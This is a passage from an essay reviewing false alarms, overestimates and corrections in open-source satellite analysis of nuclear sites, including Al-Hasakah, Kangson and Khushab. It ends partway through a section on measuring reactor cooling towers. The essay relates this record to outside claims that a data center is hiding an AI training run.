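# False alarms and retracted claims in open-source nuclear analysis, and what they imply for claims about hidden AI training runs

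## What open-source nuclear analysts do and how they go wrong

Open-source analysts draw conclusions from information that anyone can obtain, such as commercial satellite images, public records and published data. Since about 2000, when commercial satellite images became sharp enough to show individual buildings well, independent analysts have used these sources to find and describe nuclear sites that governments do not declare. Some of their findings changed diplomacy, but others were wrong, and a few of the wrong ones reached newspapers and congressional committees. This record is also relevant to newer claims that a data center is hiding the training of an AI model, because outsiders have to base those claims on much the same material.

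### The analysts and their material

A handful of American organizations produce much of the best-known work. David Albright leads the Washington-based Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS, unrelated to the armed group), which specializes in the plants that make nuclear material. The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, counts the warheads and missiles of the nuclear-armed states. 38 North publishes analysis of North Korea.

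Jeffrey Lewis built up another team at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California. Arms Control Wonk's podcast episode *North Korea's New Old Enrichment Site* (2018) shows roughly how the team works. To find a probable uranium plant in North Korea, Lewis and two colleagues went through every video they could find of two candidate facilities and matched each scene to a place on the map, crossing off buildings as they went. Middlebury is ending the Monterey institute's programs by the summer of 2027, though the center will continue. In Arms Control Wonk's *Saudi Arabia's Big Missile Reveal* (2026), Lewis gave his affiliations as Stanford and the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

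The field also includes a looser crowd of journalists, commercial firms, advocacy groups and hobbyists, among them a coin dealer who maps North Korea from satellite images (Zegart, 2022, *Understanding New Nuclear Threats*). Anyone can join and publish, and peer review is voluntary. US intelligence agencies, by contrast, train their analysts at length and require review. This slows them down and does not guarantee that they are right, as their mistaken 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons showed.

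*A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025) was written by a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check states' nuclear declarations. It divides the work into four steps, which overlap in practice: learn the background of the site, obtain images, analyze them, and draw conclusions. The background includes company announcements, trade records, scientific papers and photographs from the ground, and without it analysts can learn little from an image. Analysts often monitor a site with free, coarse images and buy a sharp one only when something changes. Krawec also asks analysts to grade their findings with words such as "possible" and "likely".

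Satellite images have improved greatly. Korda (2026) reports in *Eyes in the Sky* that the best commercial satellites now show detail of 25 centimeters or finer, enough to make out people. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night. Analysts can compare two radar passes to detect that vehicles have disturbed a road, but neither kind of satellite shows what happens under a roof.

### What gives a nuclear site away

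A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. An enrichment plant raises the uranium-235 share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges that separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A reactor that a state runs to make plutonium for weapons is called a production reactor. The amount it can make depends on the reactor's power, measured in megawatts of heat (MWt).

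Outsiders concentrate on these plants because making the material is easier to detect than assembling a weapon. Allison and Herzog point out that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, but making the material takes large installations or gives off emissions that instruments can pick up (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, 2025).

Analysts use the word "signature" for an outward sign of what happens inside a building. A centrifuge plant tends to have large open halls, an electrical substation and, if it is underground, a lot of ventilation equipment. A reactor tends to have a heavy, windowless building with few entrances, a tall stack beside it, a security fence, and a way to remove heat, such as cooling towers or channels to a river or the sea. A production reactor does not have to generate electricity, so it may lack the turbine hall of a power station.

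These signs are only tendencies, and an analyst has to know a reactor's design to interpret them. Krawec's example is the CFR-600, a Chinese power reactor that also breeds plutonium and uses liquid sodium as its coolant. A steam plume is a good sign of operation at most reactors with cooling towers, but the lack of one at the CFR-600 doesn't show that it is shut down, because the sodium system vents no visible vapor. Krawec relied instead on water flowing out to sea. States also hide evidence. Zegart recounts that Saddam Hussein's government buried telltale power lines, and that North Korea concealed a hot-water pipe from a reactor after Western reports drew attention to it.

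### Data centers and training runs

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialized chips work together, often for weeks or months, to adjust the numbers inside the model so that it does better on a large body of data. The developer then runs the finished model for users on the same kind of chips, and sometimes on the same chips. The chips sit in a data center, a building or group of buildings with a large power supply and cooling equipment. A data center's size can be expressed as IT power, which is the electrical power its computers can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. It can also be expressed in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

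A developer might keep a large training run quiet because a law or treaty requires it to report runs above a certain size, because it is using chips it obtained in breach of export controls, or simply because it does not want competitors to know. An outsider who suspected a hidden run would start with visible signs such as construction, substations, cooling equipment and purchases. A large data center is hard to hide, so the dispute would usually be about what it is used for.

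Nuclear analysts know well that identifying a machine does not establish what its owner means to do with it. In *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, Albright and Hinderstein (2003) noted that the centrifuges in the plant Iran was then building could also produce low-enriched uranium for civil purposes.

### Two claims that held up

That plant was one of the field's successes. In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, named a secret site near Natanz and called it a fuel fabrication plant. The Institute for Science and International Security bought satellite images and judged in December that this was unlikely. It thought the site might hold an enrichment plant, most likely one with gas centrifuges. According to Iran Watch, Iran acknowledged the plant in February 2003 and IAEA inspectors visited it that month. Lewis (2007) cautions,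 however, that US intelligence had suspected the site for about a year and had already given the IAEA its coordinates.

The other success began with a short video on Chinese state media. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists matched it to a desert training area where inflatable domes covered new missile silos. Korda recounts that in 2021, researchers who knew what the domes meant found three more fields, with room for 320 silos, in a single month. US Strategic Command soon confirmed the finds.

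Domes of this type also cover tennis courts in winter. A dome in a suburb would be nearly worthless as a signature of a missile silo, because practically no domed sites there are silos. But once Kristensen had tied the domes in the Chinese desert to a missile exercise, it was hard to think what else they could be.

The Natanz claim was better confirmed than the silo claim. It was checked against ground truth, meaning direct knowledge of a site from a visit, an inspection or the operator's own records. The silo claim was confirmed by a military command with better satellites, whose word is strong evidence that the silos exist but weaker evidence about how many of them will ever hold a missile.

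### Four kinds of error

An analyst can misidentify a building. Zegart lists a suspected centrifuge plant in Syria that was a cotton textile plant, and a round foundation in Iran that looked as if it might be the start of a reactor but belonged to a hotel near a shopping mall. These were false alarms, meaning reports of forbidden or secret activity where there was none. The shapes in the images were real, but many innocent buildings share them, and a sharper image of a large hall does not show what the hall is used for.

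Analysts sometimes identify something real but miscalculate its size. Albright's institute estimated the power of a reactor at Khushab, in Pakistan, at ten or more times its likely value. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist, led a class of Georgetown University students in a study of China's military tunnels, which Chinese state television had already reported on. The class concluded that the tunnels probably hid 3,000 nuclear warheads, about fifteen times what declassified US estimates and independent groups suggested at the time. Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard, traced the number to a US projection from the 1960s, which the students had assumed was accurate and extended at a constant growth rate. An overestimate like this is harder to dismiss than a false alarm, because photographs of the tunnels seem to support it.

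The third kind concerns events. An earthquake can be mistaken for a bomb test. In one case that Zegart cites, a magazine misidentified a livestock pen as the site of India's 1998 nuclear test and printed a picture of it. Analysts can't observe an event again as they can a building, so they have only instrument readings and any marks it left on the ground.

Trust in a bad source can produce any of these errors. In February 2001 the *Sunday Times* of London published a story by the journalist Gwynne Roberts claiming that Iraq had secretly tested a nuclear bomb on September 19, 1989. His informant, who called himself "Leone", had come to Roberts's hotel in northern Iraq, sketched bomb designs and given a place and time for the test. To check the story, Roberts bought satellite images of the place. Bhupendra Jasani, a professor at King's College London, examined them and found a wide tunnel under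 a lake, a railway line, a huge rectangular structure at the entrance to a shaft, and a sensitive military zone, all of which fitted the story.

Frank Pabian, a former chief nuclear inspector for the IAEA in Iraq, reviewed the same images and found no evidence of a test. The supposed tunnel was farmland watered by a natural spring. The railway was a two-lane paved highway, the rectangular structure was an irrigated field, and the military zone contained two ordinary ammunition depots. Pabian also pointed out that digging a tunnel of the size Jasani described would have produced enormous heaps of spoil, and no image showed any. Seismic data, which Pabian later examined with the geophysicist Terry Wallace, also counted against the claim.

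Jasani was looking for a tunnel in the images because Leone had described one, so the images were not the independent evidence they had seemed to be. Checking a tip against an image tests the tip only if the image could have counted against it. Pabian's question about the missing earth was such a test.

Other dubious sources are less theatrical. Lewis traced Karber's plutonium figures through Chinese blog posts to a single anonymous message on an internet forum in 1995. A source that has been right before can also be unreliable. The exile group that had drawn attention to Natanz alleged in 2015 that Iran had a secret enrichment site in Tehran, called Lavizan-3, and offered as evidence a photograph copied from a commercial website.

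### After the error

An author who learns that a claim was wrong can correct it, retract it or keep quiet. A correction changes part of a published claim and leaves the rest unchanged. After an explosion at a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz in the summer of 2020, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020) opened *Update on Assessing the Detonation at the Natanz Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center* by explaining that newer and more detailed information had led them to revise their analysis. The update is dated and names its subject, so readers can compare it with the earlier analysis.

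A retraction withdraws the claim altogether, and that can hurt the person who makes it. Zegart describes how critics responded to one government reversal. In 2007 US intelligence agencies announced, on new evidence, that Iran had halted its work on weapon design in 2003, which overturned part of their earlier judgment. Critics accused the agencies of sabotaging the president's policy or of making up for their failure over Iraq. Hardly anyone considered that the agencies had changed their minds because they had better information.

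Staying silent about an error harms an author much less than admitting it. The BBC broadcast Roberts's investigation in March 2001, and its account was still online without a correction in 2022, long after inspectors and historians had established that Iraq never succeeded in building a bomb. Allison Puccioni, a former government imagery analyst who now does open-source work, told Zegart that "very few articles are refuted in the open source community ever". This is probably because few people have the time or money to check someone else's work, rather than because the work is good, so readers can't tell whether an unrefuted claim has been checked. Analysts also have an incentive to rush. The Federation of American Scientists' *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* lists the temptation to be first at the expense of accuracy among the ethical problems that newcomers must learn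 to handle.

Nobody appears to have measured how often the field is wrong. Zegart knew of no public study that compared the field's work with classified analysis. Leede (2022), in *Spies in the Public Eye*, assembled data on 66 analysts, 44 organizations and 100 publications, but the data cover expertise, methods and technologies, not whether claims were right.

Such a score exists for US intelligence agencies. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reviewed 17 cases of countries that had pursued nuclear weapons and found that the agencies had judged three correctly, underestimated five and overestimated nine. Even that tally depends on what counts as an error. Zegart objects that they scored an estimate of France's first test as too high because it said a test would be possible by November 1959, and the test took place three months later.

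A similar count for independent analysts would need a full list of their claims, including the routine ones, and ground truth for each. Neither exists, so the known cases show how errors happen but not how often. They are also a skewed sample, because rivals spend weeks rebutting a claim only if they find it important or irritating.

Occasionally a government releases a figure that lets analysts check their estimates. In 2010 Kristensen and Robert Norris were about to publish an estimate of 5,100 warheads in the US stockpile when the Obama administration declassified the true figure of 5,113. Their estimate was very close, but it is only one estimate, and it concerns the analysts' own country, where budget papers and freedom-of-information requests had given them far more information than anyone has about North Korea.

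## Identifying a building from satellite images

An analyst who suspects that a building is a nuclear plant needs a list of the signatures such a plant must have. *Revisiting Kangsong* (Albright, 2018) gives much of that list for North Korea, whose centrifuges follow a Pakistani design called the P2. A plant full of these centrifuges needs a large hall, cooling units to keep the hall at roughly 20 degrees Celsius through the summer, and somewhere to assemble the rotors. Trucks also have to deliver cylinders of uranium and take away the enriched product, though not very often.

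The analyst also needs a list of innocent buildings that would look the same from above, such as a spinning mill or a machine shop. The analyst must then find something that only one of the possible uses would produce.

The strength of a sign as evidence depends on how much more likely it is to appear at an enrichment plant than at an ordinary arms factory. Multiplying the earlier odds that a building is an enrichment plant by the ratio of these two probabilities gives the new odds. If 95 percent of North Korean enrichment plants and 80 percent of ordinary arms factories had a security fence, the ratio would be about 1.2, and seeing a fence would raise odds of 1 to 10 only to 1.2 to 10. A sign that appeared at half of enrichment plants but only 1 percent of ordinary arms factories would raise the same odds to 5 to 1.

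Analysts rarely know these percentages, and they can't multiply the ratios for several signs unless the signs are independent. For example, if most important state factories in North Korea have a fence, staff housing and a monument to the leader, finding all three shows little more than that the factory is important.

### A spinning mill in Syria

Professionals were the first to misidentify the Syrian textile plant that Zegart counts among the field's mistakes. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been a reactor, and the agency looked for other parts of a hidden program. A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment program, had sold its centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and the agency believed he had another, unidentified customer. According to an Associated Press story of November 1, 2011, carried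 by Dawn, IAEA investigators studied satellite images of the Middle East and settled on the largest industrial complex in the Syrian city of Al-Hasakah.

They had a reason to look in that city. In 2006, a Kuwaiti newspaper had reported that relatives of President Bashar al-Assad were running secret nuclear work there, according to Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment (2011). The newspaper attributed the story to European intelligence agencies, but nobody ever confirmed it.

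The Syrian complex's resemblance to plans for a centrifuge plant impressed the investigators. Khan's network had given the plans to Libya, which handed them over when it abandoned its nuclear program. Swiss authorities seized another set while investigating a family of suspected Khan associates. A former investigator told the Associated Press that the complex matched the plans "almost exactly". It had one large building with three smaller ones around it in the same arrangement, and a similar covered parking area. The former investigator had seen no evidence that anyone ever installed centrifuges there. The IAEA asked to visit, but Syria did not answer, and the agency never named the site in its reports.

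Lewis heard that reporters were asking about the place. On October 24, a week before the Associated Press story, he published its coordinates in Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory* (2011) and invited readers to help identify it. Three photographs had led him to a textile company whose website showed many pictures of its machines. He was cautious about the website because the Internet Archive had first copied it in November 2007, two months after the Israeli raid. Syria could have converted a nuclear building and put up the website as cover.

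Three days later, Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory Revisited* (2011) reported on two Arabic articles that a student, Anna Erokhina, had found. According to the articles, the company dated from 1976 and East German machines arrived in 1983. By the time of the post, nobody in the discussion disputed that the building was a working textile mill. Suspicion had shifted to Syria's original purpose for it, which photographs of the present machinery could not establish.

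A commenter on the blog suggested that Germans should be able to check the story about the East German machines. Paul-Anton Krüger, a reporter at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, tried, and his account appears in Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011). He read the manufacturers' names off the machines in the website's photographs and started making calls. A regional representative of one manufacturer recalled that his company had installed new machines in 2003 and that some of the old ones came from Textima, an East German state firm. Krüger then called a company that had grown out of Textima and asked its chief executive, Jürgen Grobe, whether he knew the factory, and Grobe said he had built it.

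Grobe, who had supervised the project from spring 1981 until the handover in April 1984, described the layout before Krüger sent him the satellite image. The large hall held more than 75,000 spindles, and the three buildings beside it were warehouses for raw cotton, raw polyester and the finished product. The layout that had looked like a centrifuge plant with its workshops made sense for a mill.

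Lewis then obtained a May 1984 image from Landsat, a US government satellite program. The image was very coarse, but the mill was big enough to appear as a faint box, and Lewis aligned the image with a modern one using the river and roads visible in both. Khan's first documented approach to a foreign customer was to Libya in January 1984, nearly three years after Grobe had started work, so Syria had not begun this building from Khan's plans, whatever it may have wanted from him later.

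When the Associated Press interviewed Grobe for *Engineer: Suspected Syrian Nuke Site Is Textiles*, he gave the year of completion as 1981, not 1984. The difference doesn't matter much, because on either account work began before Khan's approach to Libya. An unnamed diplomat said that investigators still wanted to visit because of the resemblance. But by then the evidence that the building was a mill included an engineer's memory, a supplier's records, local press reports and a satellite image, and these did not all depend on one another.

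The public investigation took eleven days, judging by the dates the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2011) lists for Lewis's posts. IAEA experts had noticed the resemblance in 2009. Lewis was inclined to be lenient with the agency, since a reporter can call around without causing alarm. He also thought publication had done some good, because officials had been passing the rumor around in private, where nobody could test it, and it could have shaped policy toward Syria for years.

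The weak point in the original claim was the phrase "almost exactly". In Arms Control Wonk's *AP On Hasaka* (2011), Lewis noted that outsiders could not judge the match without seeing the plans, which were detailed enough to show where to put the toilet paper holders. A match at that level of detail would have been hard to dismiss as coincidence, but a large hall with three smaller buildings is much weaker evidence, because many factories need one building for work and others for storage.

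Searching a whole region also makes a chance match more likely. If one large factory in 500 happened to have this layout, an analyst who examined 1,000 of them should expect to find two. Lewis raised another possibility, that Libya's plant was meant to look like a textile factory. The resemblance would then be deliberate, but it still wouldn't be evidence against Syria.

Hibbs describes a similar mistake in Myanmar. In 2009 several websites published aerial photographs of a remote building and speculated that it was a reactor. The IAEA had already looked into the site and confirmed that the building was a machine shop.

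### Islands with no innocent explanation on the list

Lewis had considered a harmless explanation for the Al-Hasakah site from the start. Strategic Sentinel, an intelligence firm in Washington, gave such explanations much less attention in *North Korea's Mysterious New Islands* (The Diplomat, 2017). The article described at least five military facilities on small islands near North Korea's Sohae launch site, some on land that had been little more than sand twenty years earlier. The firm then considered what kind of military facilities they were.

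None of the explanations fitted well. Flat rectangular lots and wide roads suggested pads for missile-launching trucks, but the nearby buildings had no visible blast protection, and North Korea could hide such trucks more cheaply in its mountains. Anti-aircraft missiles would have made more military sense, but the images showed no radars or command posts. Missile silos were also possible, but the firm could not tell whether the new ground would support them. It also considered that the islands might be decoys.

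If none of the explanations considered fits well, the correct one may be missing. The islands could have been land reclaimed for farming, which would have roads and rectangular plots but need no radars or blast walls. Ryan Barenklau, the firm's chief executive, knew of this alternative. He told reporters that apparent observation decks had persuaded the firm that the islands were military, because Kim Jong Un likes to watch launches (South China Morning Post, *North Korea is building mysterious artificial islands, possibly for missile bases*). But North Korean leaders also inspect factories, so a viewing platform is weak evidence of a missile base. And a satellite image may not show whether a platform is for visitors at all.

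The Diplomat later updated the article to accept that the islands could be part of a civilian land reclamation project with no current or future military purpose. But it argued that North Korea might still convert them to military use someday. This made the claim almost impossible to refute, since even a working farm would be consistent with it. The update did not withdraw the military interpretation or name any feature that would distinguish a farm from a base.

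### The coal conveyor at Khushab

Pakistan's Khushab site has four reactors that make plutonium for weapons, so it was natural to suspect that any large new building there was nuclear. Albright's institute drew attention to a new group of buildings in early 2015 and followed the construction in several reports. Nothing in the early images identified the buildings, and the main worry was that Pakistan was adding another reactor.

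A second theory was that the buildings would extract tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that can increase the yield of a nuclear weapon. The theory had some basis, since Pakistan had tried to buy tritium technology in the 1980s. *Khushab Update* (Burkhard, Lach and Pabian, 2017) says only that "some" had raised this possibility, but its footnote leads to a post by the Twitter user @rajfortyseven. It cites the same post for the claim that newer Google Earth images showed possible similarities with a tritium plant. The institute then bought a sharper image, taken on July 3, 2017.

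The image showed two tall buildings that could house boilers, a large stack, a probable generator hall and the base of a long row of cooling vents. A reactor site might also have a stack and cooling vents. The most telling feature was a slanted, covered conveyor, of the kind that carries coal up to a boiler, running from a building with two large pits for loading coal. Burkhard and colleagues knew of no use for such a system in a tritium plant. They also found a new line of transmission towers running toward the site's heavy water plant, which uses a lot of electricity.

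They concluded that the buildings were probably a coal-fired power station, though they did not yet know whether the coal would come by road, rail or canal. This corrected both the institute's own earlier concern and the tritium theory. The correction depended partly on waiting, because no conveyor was visible in 2015 and closer study of those images would not have helped. An analyst who has to publish at that stage can describe the construction and list the possibilities, but has little basis for choosing among them.

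### Kangson

Analysts can also be too doubtful about a building they have identified correctly. The North Korean site that Lewis's team found in 2018 with the help of videos was a large industrial building at Kangson, near Pyongyang. The Diplomat (2018) called it, without qualification, "North Korea's first covert uranium enrichment facility". In the same article, Lewis said more cautiously that his team could not tell whether it was an enrichment plant, only that the building was suitable and had "no obvious inconsistencies" with that use.

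The main hall measured 110 by 50 meters, and a long wall enclosed the site. The site also had apartment blocks that could house staff, and monuments of a kind that often commemorate a leader's visit, although state media had never shown a leader there. In eight winter images, the hall's roof was bare while snow covered the roofs around it. A bare roof shows that something inside gives off heat, but it doesn't identify the source. The cooling equipment of a data center would also give off heat. The strongest support for the enrichment claim was an unnamed US government source, who told the magazine that this was the site American intelligence called Kangson.

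Michael Madden objected within weeks, pointing out in 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) that scores of North Korean factories have fences, worker housing and monuments to the ruling family. The access road from a major highway, 1.4 kilometers away, had no checkpoint. A missile factory two miles to the west had more security than the supposed enrichment plant. Madden also argued that the specialized army brigades that build nuclear sites would have left visible traces if North Korea had moved them there. He thought the building was probably an extension of the missile factory.

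Albright had revealed the suspected plant in May 2018 without knowing exactly where it was, and in October he examined the building that Lewis's team had found. According to purchasing records, North Korea bought enough material for 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges around 2002 and 2003, years before it built the known plant at its Yongbyon nuclear center. The purchases gave some support to the idea that an older enrichment plant existed somewhere, but they didn't indicate that it was this building.

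Several features worried Albright. Two rows of windows suggested at least two floors, which was unusual for a Pakistani-style plant, and experts told him that a country building its first such plant would struggle to put centrifuges on more than one floor. He could find no cooling units like those at Yongbyon. Trucks seemed to come and go much more often than an enrichment plant would need. He could think of an explanation for each anomaly, but he considered it "premature" to treat the identification as definitive.

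Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, made the fullest technical case against enrichment at Kangson in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020). Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads that protect them from vibration and weigh several hundred kilograms each. Heinonen thought these pads were too heavy for an upper floor, and a heavy floor above the centrifuges could fall on them in an earthquake. If the building instead had a single tall hall in the middle, the hall was higher than the six meters that P2 centrifuges require. Tall halls surrounded by small workshops are common in machine shops.

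Heinonen also saw no air conditioning, no workshops for maintaining centrifuges, and no separate building for transferring uranium gas between cylinders, all of which an enrichment plant ought to have. At full capacity, such a plant should have sent or received 40 to 60 standard cylinders a year, but a United Nations panel had reported that governments watching the site had noticed no such transfers. He concluded that Kangson more likely made parts for centrifuges, but added that only an inspection could establish what it did.

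This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2020. A machine shop explained the tall hall, the frequent trucks and the ordinary factory gate. But several of the objections relied on the absence of certain features from the images, and a missing feature counts against a claim only if the available images would probably have shown it if it existed. Albright had allowed for hidden pipes and buried power lines. Madden's argument depended on North Korea placing and guarding this plant as it did its other weapons sites.

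The argument changed on September 13, 2024, when North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among centrifuges at an unnamed site. The same day, the news service NK Pro and a team at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies identified the site as probably Kangson, according to the center's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024).

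Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site* (2024) describes how Lewis reached this conclusion. He compared the columns and internal layout in the photographs with satellite images of the main building under construction in 2002, before the roof hid the interior. He also matched beams and supports to images of an annex that North Korea had added to the building earlier in 2024.

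Heinonen was not persuaded. He thought the partitions visible during construction of the annex suited offices and storage better than centrifuges, and he suggested that Kim had visited a third site that nobody outside North Korea had identified. This was possible, since the photographs gave no location. But the unknown site would have needed a main hall with similar columns and an extension that resembled Kangson's new annex. That would be a big coincidence, though how big depends on how standard North Korean factory designs are.

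The IAEA, by contrast, became more confident that the building was an enrichment plant. In August 2018 it wrote that the building was "not inconsistent" with one, which Albright called a weak endorsement. In November 2024 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, found in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the photographed halls were consistent with both Kangson's main building and the annex. He called the site an "undeclared enrichment facility".

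The IAEA has since become more specific. *North Korea has built a new uranium enrichment facility*, a Reuters story published in Egypt Independent, describes an August 2026 IAEA report that found indications that the Kangson annex had begun operating in January. The report also covered a new two-story plant at Yongbyon, where photographs from a visit by Kim in June showed centrifuges on both floors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) notes that the Yongbyon building resembles the one at Kangson.

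So North Korea does install centrifuges upstairs, which weakens a general objection Heinonen made. It weakens Albright's doubt about Kangson's main hall less, because North Korea built that hall more than twenty years earlier, when it had much less experience.

The identification of Kangson is now well supported, but no inspector has confirmed it. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the agency has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and depends on satellite images and open sources. The agency's agreement with Lewis is therefore an experienced judgment made without visiting the site.

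Everything that analysts had seen from above at Kangson was consistent with a machine shop. Photographs from inside the hall ruled that out by showing rows of centrifuges, but analysts had them only because North Korea chose to publish them. At Khushab, the evidence that ruled out a tritium plant was a coal conveyor, which was visible in satellite images once it had been built.

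## Estimating size and output

After identifying a reactor, an analyst usually wants to know how much plutonium it can make. Albright (2015), in *Pakistan's Inventory of Weapon-Grade Uranium and Weapon-Grade Plutonium Dedicated to Nuclear Weapons*, estimates this by multiplying the reactor's power in MWt by the number of days, the average share of full power at which it runs over those days, and the plutonium formed per megawatt-day of heat. For the reactors at Khushab, he takes the last number to be 0.95 to 0.97 grams. A 50 MWt reactor that runs at full power for 220 days a year would therefore make about 10.5 kilograms of plutonium annually.

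An outsider has to infer a reactor's power, and estimates of plutonium output and bomb numbers are proportional to it. An analyst who puts the power ten times too high will therefore overestimate both tenfold. Albright's institute made an error of about this size at Khushab in 2006.

### The ring at Khushab

On July 24, 2006, Albright and his colleague Paul Brannan published satellite images of a second reactor under construction at Khushab, near the one that Pakistan had started in 1998. In an image from June 2005, before the building had a roof, they could see a round metal object about 5 meters across. Albright and Brannan (2006), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery Suggests Pakistan is Building a Second, Much Larger Plutonium*, took this to be the reactor vessel, the tank that holds the fuel and the heavy water. (Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor that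 uses it can run on natural uranium.)

They estimated from the diameter that the reactor could operate at more than 1,000 MWt, compared with about 50 MWt for the first one. If it ran at full power for 220 days a year, it would make over 200 kilograms of plutonium annually, enough for 40 to 50 weapons at 4 to 5 kilograms each. They wrote that the estimate was uncertain without confirmation from Pakistan. But the calculation did not reflect their doubt about the object itself, which they had called a "possible reactor vessel" when describing the image and now called "the vessel".

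Albright and Brannan's report also contained a reason to doubt their size estimate. A reactor of this size might need 100 to 150 tonnes of heavy water, and they estimated that Pakistan's plant at Khushab could make 13 tonnes a year. Filling the reactor would take all of the plant's output for about 8 to 12 years. They treated this as a possible explanation for the slow pace of construction, but it could equally have meant that the reactor was smaller than they thought.

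The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page, with the figure of 40 to 50 bombs a year in the headline. Lewis admired the discovery and spent a few days trying to reproduce the calculation, as he recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Pak Bomb Factory* (2006). People he asked told him that reactors of the same type produce roughly the same power per cubic meter of core. If the new vessel were three times as wide and three times as tall as the old one, it would have 27 times the volume and produce 27 times the old reactor's 50 MWt, or 1,350 MWt. This was close to the institute's figure, but the institute could not have taken all the inputs from the images, which showed the new vessel's width but not its height. The old vessel was hidden inside a finished building.

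Lewis concluded that an insider had probably helped the institute. The Bush administration was trying to get a nuclear agreement with India through Congress, and according to the *Post* it had decided not to tell Congress about the Pakistani reactor. An official who disliked the agreement would have had a motive to leak.

The administration soon rejected the estimate. Arms Control Wonk's *Pakistani Pu Reactor and Reprocessing* records that a White House spokesman called it "wrong", and that other officials told the *New York Times* the new reactor was about the same size as the old one. These officials probably had better images than the institute. But they had a political reason to play down the reactor and released no evidence, so outsiders could not fully rely on their word.

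The institute explained its reasoning more fully on August 4 in *Further Discussion of the New, Large Khushab Reactor* (Albright and Brannan, 2006), which compared the object with the similarly sized vessels of the American production reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina. Those reactors started in the mid-1950s with a rated power of about 300 MWt. Their operators soon raised this to between 500 and 1,000 MWt, and within a decade to more than 2,000. Heavy water is expensive, so Pakistan would be under pressure to get as much power as possible from the vessel. The reply also confirmed part of Lewis's guess, because it relied on "knowledgeable sources" for the claim that the first reactor's vessel was much smaller.

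The Savannah River comparison was weaker support than it seemed. If vessels of one size had run at anything from 300 to more than 2,000 MWt, a diameter of 5 meters left the power uncertain by a factor of about seven, even if the object was a vessel. The estimate also depended heavily on which reactor was used for comparison. India's Dhruva, a heavy-water reactor that has also produced plutonium, generates 100 MWt in a vessel about 3.7 meters across. Scaling that vessel up proportionally to a diameter of 5 meters, with the same power per cubic meter, gives only about 240 MWt.

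Thomas Cochran, a physicist who directed the nuclear program of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the object was shielding and that a smaller vessel would go inside it. Albright and Brannan rejected this in their August reply. An expert had told them that builders make the vessel first and then put the shielding around it. The two also expected shielding to be concrete reinforced with wire and thin bars, but earlier images had shown substantial metal rings outside the building before a crane lifted them in.

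Cochran (2006) replied on September 8 in *What is the Size of Khushab II?*, using the dimensions of real reactors. NRX, a Canadian research reactor from 1947, and CIRUS, which Canada supplied to India, both had vessels about 2.7 meters across and powers of about 40 MWt. At CIRUS, graphite surrounded the vessel, and two cast-iron rings surrounded the graphite to stop radiation. The rings were about 4.7 meters across on the inside and 5.4 meters on the outside, which matched the object at Khushab. Iron rings would also explain the metal pieces the crane had lifted into the building.

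The order of construction was also wrong for a heavy-water reactor. Cochran had found none whose builders assembled the vessel on site before they built the vault. Workers made Dhruva's vessel in a central workshop, where they could machine it precisely, and then had to fit it into a vault about 6 meters across. Even the vessels of Canadian power reactors, which exceed 2,000 MWt, came complete from factories.

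These cases showed only that the ring could be shielding. Cochran acknowledged that NRX and CIRUS were old designs and did not suggest that Pakistan was copying them. Another argument, which depended less on the design, was that the walls of Dhruva's vessel are stainless steel between 2 and 6.5 centimeters thick, while the satellite image had a resolution of 70 centimeters. Such thin, light-colored walls would hardly appear as a thick dark ring. Cast-iron shielding about 30 centimeters thick was a better match, but it is also narrower than one pixel, so nobody could measure the ring's thickness reliably.

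Cochran concluded that the reactor's power was probably between 40 and 100 MWt. He also pointed out that the reactor building was slightly smaller than Dhruva's and less than half the size of one at Savannah River. This comparison added little, since he agreed with the institute that a building's size is a poor guide to the power of the reactor inside.

In October, Albright and Brannan (2006) wrote in *ISIS Update on Khushab Reactor* that they still believed the images showed a reactor capable of "far more powerful operation" than Cochran allowed. They did not consider the question settled, and they asked the American and Pakistani governments to publish evidence for their own figures, including evidence of how far Pakistan could later raise the reactor's power.

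### Measuring the cooling towers

By then Cochran had proposed a way to settle the question. The Khushab reactors show no sign of generating electricity, so nearly all their heat has to leave through the cooling system, which is outdoors where satellites can measure it. The Institute for Science and International Security had itself used this method on the first reactor. Its *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab, Pakistan* (2000) estimated from the size of the cooling towers that they could remove 50 to 100 megawatts of heat.

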